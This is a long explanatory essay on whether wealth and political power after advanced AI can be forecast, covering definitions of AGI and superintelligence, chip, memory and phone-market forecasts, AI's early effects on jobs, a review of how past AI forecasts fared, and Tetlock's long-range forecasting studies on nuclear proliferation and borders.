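# Can economic dominance and politics after advanced AI be predicted?

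## What is being claimed when people say the world after advanced AI cannot be predicted?

Governments, companies and independent researchers put a good deal of effort into forecasting the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly over the next few years. They publish numerical forecasts of how many chips the industry will buy, how much electricity its data centres will use, and which jobs the software will take over. Many of the same people decline to say who will be rich, or which country will be in charge, a few years after AI systems better than any human expert are on sale to everyone. The usual claim is that near-term effects can be forecast but the later distribution of wealth and power cannot.

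People with quite different stakes in AI say that its effects will be hard or impossible to predict. The economist Kaushik Basu, who wants the industry curbed, writes in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that "no one knows what kind of world it will produce". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, but in the same post, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he found it "hard to even imagine" what people would have discovered by 2035. The shift from more to less predictable is clearest in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that it expects AI to speed up AI research, and it warns that these dynamics are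 "inherently much less predictable".

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the economically valuable work that people can do, though definitions vary. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, sets the bar at 90% of knowledge-work jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists other definitions based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10% a year. If AGI is defined by 10% growth, the prediction that AGI will bring fast growth is true by definition.

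Superhuman AI outperforms the best people across most cognitive work, including strategy and research. "Superintelligence" usually means something stronger. Eli Lifland, another of the *AI 2027* writers, said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he uses the word for AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* points out that this term, unlike the other two, is defined by effects rather than abilities. A superhuman system that has no effect outside one laboratory is not yet transformative.

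That gap matters because the claim is about the period after superhuman AI becomes widely available, and so after diffusion, the spread of a technology by sale, copying, theft or independent discovery. Alexander gives even odds that AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive less than four years after AGI, and even odds that AGI will take over half of knowledge work in less than ten years. By his estimates, superhuman systems will probably arrive while businesses are still adopting AGI. Two people who agree that nobody can foresee the world "a few years after" may therefore have different decades in mind.

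Economic dominance is a lasting position in which one country, bloc or company produces so much of world output that rivals cannot catch up. A company can lead its rivals without being dominant. Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, but that its lead "could be fleeting" because Google was raising $80 billion for its own expansion.

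The last term, the prediction horizon, is the distance into the future beyond which forecasts of a given quantity do no better than a guess or a base rate (how often such things have happened before). Each quantity has its own horizon. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can predict that far ahead whether it will rain that day. The claim is that the horizon for who holds wealth and power falls when superhuman AI becomes widely available, or very soon after, whenever that happens.

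Many people call this point the singularity, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts two meanings in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil means an unmistakable break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman, who said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, means a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal.

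### Four ways to be unpredictable

Sometimes an outcome is unpredictable because it depends on chance. A lottery player who knows exactly how the machine works still cannot predict the numbers, and more study would not help. The player can still calculate the exact odds, which are about one in 14 million for six numbers out of 49. Chance also tends to average out over long periods. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A scenario writer who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include it. But if the months are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three.

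Weather is a different case. The physics is well understood, and tomorrow's rain is fairly easy to forecast, but small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose an error of size *e* doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size *L*. The forecast then lasts log₂(*L*/*e*) days, so instruments that halve the initial error extend it by only one day.

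Derek Shiller makes a point that sounds similar in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026). Shiller thinks forecasters can extend present trends to 2030 without too much doubt, but 2035 will depend on what happens in 2030, and 2040 on what happens in 2035. This dependence alone does not make errors grow. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, though each position depends on the one before. The weather comparison holds only if small differences in 2030 would become large ones by 2040.

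A forecaster may also have the wrong model, or no model. Basu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which gets a pat from the farmer every morning and expects another, until one morning the farmer wrings its neck. More careful records of the patting would not have helped the chicken predict this. Alexander reports a similar gap at the centre of his own forecasts. Nobody knows how research talent and computing power combine to produce AI progress when AI supplies far more talent than there are computers to run experiments on. Progress might fizzle out for lack of computing power, or it might "go vertical". The essay *Is This the Singularity?* attributes much the same idea to Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that machines of superhuman intelligence would force people to discard their old models.

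*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a "forecastability test" for whether AI is still an ordinary technology. Under this test, AI remains ordinary as long as simple scaling models keep predicting how well AI systems perform, while abrupt failures of those predictions across many areas would suggest a real break. The test is sensible to track, but it gives little warning because a model can predict well right up until it fails.

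The last difficulty is predicting what a more skilled mind will do. Someone who hires a very good lawyer may know what the lawyer is trying to achieve, but cannot say beforehand which arguments the lawyer will make in court. The choice of arguments isn't random, but it takes more skill than the client has. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, applies this reasoning to superintelligence and calls it "by definition unpredictable", though whether that follows is a separate and long-running dispute. An AI's aims may also be unclear. The *AI 2027* team made themselves choose one specific hypothesis about what their imagined AI would want, and Lifland recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

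The practical response depends on which of these a person means. Research can repair a bad model. When errors grow over time, it can extend a forecast only a little further, and it can't help predict a lottery. When the difficulty is predicting a cleverer agent, research is probably most useful if it studies what the agent wants. People who call the world after advanced AI unpredictable seldom say which problem they mean, and they may well mean several at once.

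### Direction, size, date and winner

Predictability also depends on whether the forecast is about the direction of a change, its size, its timing or who gains from it. Suppose an analyst in 2020 had written that AI would raise demand for chips, that sales of AI chips would double by 2025, that the rush would begin once driverless taxis were common, and that Intel would sell most of the chips. Only the direction would have been right. Demand rose many times over, the rush followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Nvidia profited most. An investor who correctly expected demand to rise but bought Intel shares would have done badly.

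Each detail added to a forecast is another chance to be wrong. Suppose the analyst was 90% sure of the direction, 50% sure of the size, 50% sure of the date and 40% sure of the winner, with each estimate assuming the earlier ones were right. The full forecast then had a 9% chance of coming true. Lifland describes the same trade-off for writers, since vague statements are more likely to be true but detailed ones give other people something to argue with.

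Forecasters of AI often take a position on some of these points and leave others open. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of "digital minds", AI systems with traits such as agency and personality, by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He is firm about the direction but very uncertain about the size, with a 95% confidence interval that covers several orders of magnitude. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That warning gives a direction and a comparison but no figure. The company has backed the narrower forecast about computing with money, agreeing to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

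When growth is fast, an error about the date also causes an error about the size. If demand doubles every year, a forecaster who has the curve right but places it a year too early will overestimate demand at any given date by a factor of two. In *AI 2027*, the AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything in one year. AI Futures Project thought this might plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower, which would mean anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

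Who will win is a different sort of question. *AI 2027* predicts a 30% rise in the stock market in 2026, but it gives the leading AI company an invented name, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. It puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind.

A good forecast of world growth can still leave open which country will have the largest economy. Let *xᵢ* be the output of country *i*, so its share of world output is *xᵢ* / Σ*xⱼ*. If AI multiplies every country's output by the same factor *g*, then *g* cancels, so even an exact forecast of *g* would not help predict how the shares will change. Shares change only when countries grow at different rates, and small differences are enough. If two countries produce 52% and 48% of their combined output, and the smaller one grows about 0.8 percentage points a year faster, it catches up in ten years. A forecast of world growth under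 AI that was off by 0.8 points would be very accurate, but an error of that size in the gap between the two countries' growth rates is enough to change which one is predicted to lead.

Some people do forecast the winners, and they base their forecasts on those differences. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander replies to an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that once AI does all the work, people can no longer rise by founding companies. According to the argument, everyone will also have about equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same rate of return, which will keep today's fortunes in their present proportions permanently. This is the case in which only *g* changes. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and power, likewise warns that present power structures may become "permanent and frozen". These forecasts don't depend on how fast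 the economy will grow, but they do require equal returns or some other assumption that keeps relative positions fixed.

### Even odds and helplessness

The claim that an outcome cannot be predicted is much weaker than the claim that every outcome is equally likely, though the two are easily confused. The second claim is not even well defined, because the probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the question is whether the United States will lead the world economy after advanced AI, yes or no, even odds give it a probability of one half. If the question is whether the leader will be the United States, China or someone else, even odds give it one third, although nothing about the world has changed. People without special knowledge don't usually assume even odds either. A passenger who knows nothing about aircraft still expects the plane to land safely, because planes nearly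 always do.

People can also be very unsure about the future and still think some outcomes are likelier than others. Alexander, despite that large gap in the middle of his model, puts the chance of an AI-related underclass lasting more than a generation at 20%, and the chance that life in 2100 looks like utopia to the people living it at 40%. Both estimates may be wrong, but they are consistent with his uncertainty.

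An admission of uncertainty can also become a forecast when others repeat it. OpenAI cautioned investors that it may be "difficult to know what role money will play" in a world with AGI. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* presented this as a warning that AGI may make money obsolete, though OpenAI's statement is equally consistent with money becoming more important.

It also doesn't follow from "nobody can predict it" that "nothing we do matters". Basu rejects that inference because people can change what they do, whereas a chicken that saw the truth could only panic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the effects of powerful AI to be "even more unpredictable" than those of past technologies, but he also says that human action can greatly change how likely the risks are. These views are compatible. If the outcome depends on decisions that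 people have not yet made, that is one reason nobody can foresee it, and it is also why the decisions matter. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also said in November 2026 that how humanity acts over the next year will greatly affect the world it ends up in, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

If the world after advanced AI resembles the weather, almost everything people do now will affect it, but nobody can steer it because nobody can predict what effect an action will have. Opening a window today may change next month's weather, but nobody can know whether it will bring rain. How much this should worry a government choosing an AI policy depends on which features of the outcome behave like the weather and which behave more like the marble in the bowl.

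## Which effects of advanced AI can be foreseen a few years ahead?

Some of the factories that will supply the AI industry in 2028 are already under construction. In October 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced another factory in the city of Tainan, with volume production to start in the first half of 2028. The factory will not make chips in 2027, however high demand rises or however good the next AI model is. An analyst can roughly estimate how many advanced chips the world can make next year by counting the factories that are open or nearly finished.

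Shiller trusts present trends as a guide up to 2030 because companies can hardly change their industrial plans and carry out the new ones within five years, and social norms also change slowly. Shiller thinks forecasts for 2030 would be fairly reliable even if AGI arrived in 2027, because businesses would not deploy it everywhere at once and infrastructure shortages would not end immediately.

Long lead times limit the supply of chips but don't guarantee demand for them. If AI companies ran out of money in 2027, the Tainan factory could still open on time and have few customers. It is therefore safer to forecast a maximum number of chips than an exact number.

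### Chips, memory and power

TSMC is building far more factories than usual. According to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), its chief executive said in October that it had nearly 25 projects under way. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* puts the number of factories at around 20, up from the usual four or five at once. The last stage of building a factory takes most of a year. At TSMC's second factory in Arizona, the building is complete and workers are installing the machines, but volume production will not begin until the third quarter of 2027.

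TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). For 2027, analysts expect $75 billion on average, while the bank UBS expects $90 billion. Both figures are increases, but the increase UBS expects is more than twice as large. TSMC has done better at forecasting its own sales. In July it expected growth of slightly more than 40% for the year, and in October it raised that to 44%.

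Memory chips are also scarce. AI processors need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers have moved production to it from the ordinary memory in phones and computers, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* (2026). The American manufacturer Micron has committed more than 75% of its planned output for fiscal 2027. Some of its contracts run to 2031, and customers have backed them with $32 billion in financial pledges. In South Korea, SK hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

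These contracts are better evidence than the manufacturers' opinions, because customers who have pledged money would lose something by backing out. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) describes SK hynix and Samsung as "sold out until 2029", which evidently doesn't mean that every chip is under a signed contract. The manufacturers also benefit if customers believe the shortage will last, since worried customers sign long contracts. Memory shortages have ended in gluts before, because every manufacturer expanded at once.

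The industry seems to agree that the shortage will continue through 2027, but forecasts of when it will end differ. The market research firm IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028. Samsung said in July that shortages would probably last through 2028, and SK hynix now says 2030.

The chips then need buildings. In June 2026 forecasters expected, on average, that the largest cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 22% in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The investment bank Goldman Sachs expected about 45%, which would bring the total to $1.1 trillion. Growth of 22% from the same starting point would bring it to about $925 billion, so the two forecasts for the following year differed by about $175 billion.

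Electricity supply is often the slowest part to expand. A large data centre takes a year or two to build, while a new long-distance transmission line in the United States commonly takes about a decade. Companies can sometimes avoid the wait. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in about four months, partly by bringing in mobile gas generators. A forecast based on normal lead times would have put that data centre's opening a year or more too late. Lead times are more reliable for chip factories than for electricity, because spending more money does less to shorten the time a chip factory takes.

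### How the shortage reached phones

The AI boom is already making phones more expensive. In its forecast of 2 December 2026, IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and by another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The average phone would cost $682 in 2027, up from $586 in 2026. IDC mainly blames the memory shortage, since AI orders and multi-year contracts take up roughly half of manufacturers' available capacity. New memory factories are due in 2028, but IDC expects their output to go first to AI and servers, which are more profitable. It also expects PC shipments to fall by 13.9% and then 11.2%, to their lowest level since 2005. IDC's analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if AI slows down, according to Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*.

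The cause and effect here are simple, and a year earlier IDC correctly predicted that phone shipments would fall, but not by how much. In November 2025 it expected a fall of between 0.9% and 5.2% in 2026, and called the larger figure pessimistic, according to Kundu (2026) in *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch*. Three months later it forecast a fall of 12.9%. The forecast rose to 16.7% in August, according to Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. By December it was down to 14%, still almost three times the pessimistic figure.

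IDC's forecast for 2027 has even changed direction. In February 2026 it expected smartphone shipments to recover by 2% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (2026). It thought memory prices would stabilize by the middle of that year. Once it expected the shortage to last longer, it changed its forecast to a 12.6% fall. IDC understood how memory prices affect phone sales, but misjudging when the shortage would end was enough to make it forecast a recovery instead of a fall.

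IDC has been more consistent about who will gain. In February it expected Apple and Samsung to take sales from makers of cheap phones, whose profit margins are too thin to absorb the cost of memory. Its December figures for Apple fit this, since they imply that iPhones will rise from about 23% of phones shipped in 2026 to 26% in 2027. So winners can sometimes be foreseen when all companies face the same shock and some are visibly better able to survive it.

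### From tasks to jobs

AI can do part of a job long before it can replace the worker. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks, such as revising a financial report. Each person had help from one of 13 language models, chosen at random, or from none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. At that rate, five years of progress would cut it by about a third.

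The models helped much more with analysis and writing than with tasks that required several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart and emailing it. The weaker result for multi-step tasks is probably out of date, because the participants used a plain chat window and by late 2026 AI agents could do many such tasks from start to finish. Merali also found that the models' unaided work improved as companies trained them with more computing power, but the work people did with their help did not. This finding may hold for longer. People seem to have stopped once the result was good enough. If so, customers don't benefit from much of the improvement in AI.

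Businesses also take time to start using AI. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that a quarter of American businesses use it, and that the share rose by only 0.4 percentage points in the latest figures. Slow adoption is normal; Shiller points out that smartphones took about ten years after the first iPhone to saturate their market.

An employer who needs fewer people can leave vacancies unfilled, which is easier than firing anyone, so young people looking for their first office job would notice first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found evidence of this in 2025. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, with little effect on older workers.

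Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark in the same year, but it was unrelated to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers, we would expect firms that use it to hire fewer of them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, review both studies and suggest the cause may be a broader change in demand, in how firms organise work, or in the supply of workers.

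The Danish result is a serious problem for the simple explanation, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI next year, or because it has lost customers to a rival that already uses AI. A comparison of firms with and without AI would miss both effects.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and a group called RAISE US published more evidence in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, mainly because employers had not hired people in the first place. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers said higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might also be to blame.

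The size of this gap depends heavily on the trend used to measure it. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and there would be 33.4 million if they had followed the trend. Growth about 0.7 percentage points a year below trend since 2019 would explain the whole gap, and many things could cause a slowdown that small. The report's figures on job advertisements are better evidence that AI is involved. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised jobs was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while the share across the whole economy had hardly changed. Interest rates went up for every industry, so they don't easily explain that difference.

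Layoffs are a poorer guide. In a December 2026 report covered by Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023. It also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. One number can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other, because they cover different periods and measure different things. The layoff figure is based on announcements and leaves out vacancies that employers decided not to fill.

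Such announcements also vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness did not change that much over those months, so the numbers probably depend as much on what companies want to tell investors as on what the software can do.

AI's effect on total employment is still too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In June Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing US employment by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month, according to Barchart's *Billionaire Sam Altman Says OpenAI Was ‘Pretty Wrong’ About AI Jobs* (2026). Over a year, that is less than 0.1% of American employment. Economists expected payrolls to grow by 90,000 in November, but they shrank by 6,000, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026). That error was almost nine times the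 estimated monthly effect of AI.

A survey of more than 8,000 employers by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also found little effect overall. Of the firms that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Among firms that don't use AI, 12% had made cuts. This is evidence against large job losses so far, but it doesn't prove that AI is harmless to jobs, because firms that were growing anyway may be more likely to buy AI. A small national effect can also be large for some people. Employment in American call centres, for example, is 39% below its trend.

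### How well the forecasters did

Old predictions are the best test of whether the near term is predictable. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

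In the table, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are sets of very hard problems in mathematics and programming, respectively. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
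| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
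| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

All seven forecasts were too low or too late, but these errors may share a cause. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts of its test scores and its revenue will be wrong together. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, but Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts overall, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario.

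Todd gives two reasons for the error. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also underestimated how fast low scores could rise. If a score keeps doubling, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A model that scores 4% is four doublings away from 64%, even though its score looks hopeless.

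The errors vary widely in size. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was about five months too late, while the researchers' forecast for when a famous mathematics problem would be solved was about 28 years too late. Todd gave that event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Revenue grows month by month, so forecasters can extend the curve and correct it as they go, but they have no such curve for an open problem.

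Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or total employment by now. Altman said in 2026 that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, because he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then.

The stock market in autumn 2026 was even harder to predict. Anyone who expected demand for AI chips to stay strong was right, but could still have lost money by buying or selling at the wrong time. According to 张, TSMC's American-listed shares fell by nearly 3% at one point on the day in October when the company raised its sales forecast, though they soon recovered most of the loss.

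Shares in memory companies moved much further, plunging after a Chinese competitor, CXMT, announced a new chip design. Then, in late October, SK hynix reported record revenue and said the shortage would last until 2030, and its shares rose 10.9% in a day, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026). An investor who had foreseen the shortage but sold during the plunge would have missed that rise.

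A share price already includes what most investors expect. If everyone knows that memory will be scarce, the price already reflects the scarcity, and it moves when something surprises investors. A correct forecast of demand is therefore little help in deciding when to buy or sell. The same problem affects any forecast of who will be rich, because most of the wealth that AI has created so far consists of shares.

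In these cases, forecasters predicted the size of a change fairly closely when the work behind it was already under way, as with TSMC's sales, or when little changed, as with output and employment. They got the direction right but the size wrong for test scores, AI revenue and the 2026 fall in phone sales. IDC's early forecast for 2027 phone sales now looks wrong even in direction.

The success with employment may be the least reassuring of these results, because a forecast of little change is right every year until a large change comes. It was right this time largely because businesses were slow to use what AI could already do. If they start to adopt it much faster, employment figures from the slow years will not have helped forecasters foresee the effects.

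## How quickly do political and economic forecasts lose accuracy with distance?

Todd's review covered 18 months of forecasts. Forecasting who will hold power after superhuman AI may mean predicting ten or twenty years ahead, and very few people have made political forecasts that far ahead that could be scored. Most of the evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began asking specialists for numerical forecasts in the 1980s.

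### From one year to five

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts about the future of some 60 countries. He asked, for example, whether the ruling party would keep its majority at the next election, and whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Most questions had three possible answers, so random guesses would be right about a third of the time. The experts did better than that, but specialists were hardly more accurate than people from other fields, and they had trouble beating a simple rule based on how often leaders had fallen, policies had changed and economies had slowed down in the past.

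Forecasts by the experts in Tetlock's study were already inaccurate after a year or two, and their accuracy fell slowly after that. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's review for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gives the underlying scores. The forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in what happened over one or two years, and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. That decline is smaller than Tetlock suggested when he later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", a line people often cite as proof that longer forecasts are hopeless.

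A later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, showed how accuracy changes within the first year. Ordinary forecasters were almost always on the right side of 50% just before a question closed, but a year earlier they had done about as well as chance. Superforecasters were well above chance a year ahead, and roughly as accurate then as they were four months ahead. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. How far ahead people can predict therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the question.

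### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also asked small groups for much longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They wanted questions of middling difficulty, easier than naming the American president 25 years ahead but harder than judging whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. They chose to ask which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would run, both of which change slowly.

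Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes, and one person could be both. Each group considered 21 possible nuclear powers, mostly countries, and estimated how likely each was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to have tested one, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation.

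The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The forecasters were compared with a rule that gave every country the same probability of change, equal to the share of cases that actually changed. This rule is hard to beat because it uses shares that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

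| Topic | Years ahead | Share that changed | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with distance on both topics, about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation. Part of this growth occurs because more things change in 25 years than in five, which also makes the base-rate rule less accurate, so it is more informative to compare the forecasters with the rule at each distance. At 25 years, the proliferation experts still had only half the rule's error. On borders, forecasters had about a third less error than the rule at 5 and 10 years, but only about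 an eighth less at 25. If the prediction horizon is the point where forecasts stop beating the base rate, the border forecasters were getting close to theirs by 25 years.

Expertise helped in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the engineering needed to build a bomb is well understood, while nobody has comparably firm principles for predicting when a region will secede. They suggest that someone could reproduce most of the experts' judgments by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies or sanctions could persuade it to stop. In 1997, one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan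 tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Another, simpler reason is probably that a weapons programme takes years and is hard to hide completely, whereas a border can move within months of a government's collapse. In 1997 a specialist could see some weapons programmes already under way, much as an analyst today can count unfinished chip factories.

The study's main weakness is that the same three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, supply every case of proliferation in the data, so the evidence that experts can spot new nuclear powers depends on them alone. Still, the experts distinguished the cases that happened from those that did not better than non-experts did. At 25 years, they gave average probabilities of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. The experts also still do better when the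 researchers rescore the forecasts as though Iran had built a bomb.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other faults. Participants spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The experts were self-identified. The researchers had chosen topics on which forecasters had a fair chance, and the period was calm. They also fitted a curve to the errors and extended it, which suggested that border forecasts would be no better than a coin toss after about 50 years, while the proliferation experts would still be ahead after 100. That result deserves little weight because this kind of curve eventually rises towards the worst possible score for everyone, and measurements at three distances cannot establish its shape.

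The study refutes the strongest sceptical claim, that nobody can forecast anything political 25 years ahead. It is much weaker evidence about any topic it did not cover. Tetlock and colleagues mention countries' rankings by economic output as another variable that changes slowly and that people might be able to forecast, but they scored no forecasts of these rankings.

### Why few other long forecasts can be scored

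Three countries are a small sample. People published many more long-range forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s, but when Muehlhauser studied them for Open Philanthropy, he found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague. In 1964, for instance, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Others were precise and fairly accurate. In 1980, forecasters expected the world to have 6.35 billion people in 2000, and it had about 6.1 billion.

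Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women who would have jobs in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual share was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But researchers working for Muehlhauser marked the forecast wrong because they treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

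Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, and words are too vague to replace them. In 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Without probabilities, being right half the time could be excellent or terrible, depending on how sure the forecaster was. We also usually can't tell how hard the questions were, because nobody recorded what a simple extrapolation or an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since in most cases nobody planned to check their predictions.

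People who argue about long-range forecasting therefore tend to rely on anecdotes about famous successes or failures. Because usable records are scarce, anyone who says exactly how far ahead politics can be predicted, whether five years or fifty, is mostly guessing. The scarcity doesn't show that long-range forecasts fail.

### When the rate changes

Some long-term forecasts can be calculated from short-term ones, as with Lifland's wild event that had a 3% chance of happening each month. If an event has probability *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A risk of 1% a year becomes 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century.

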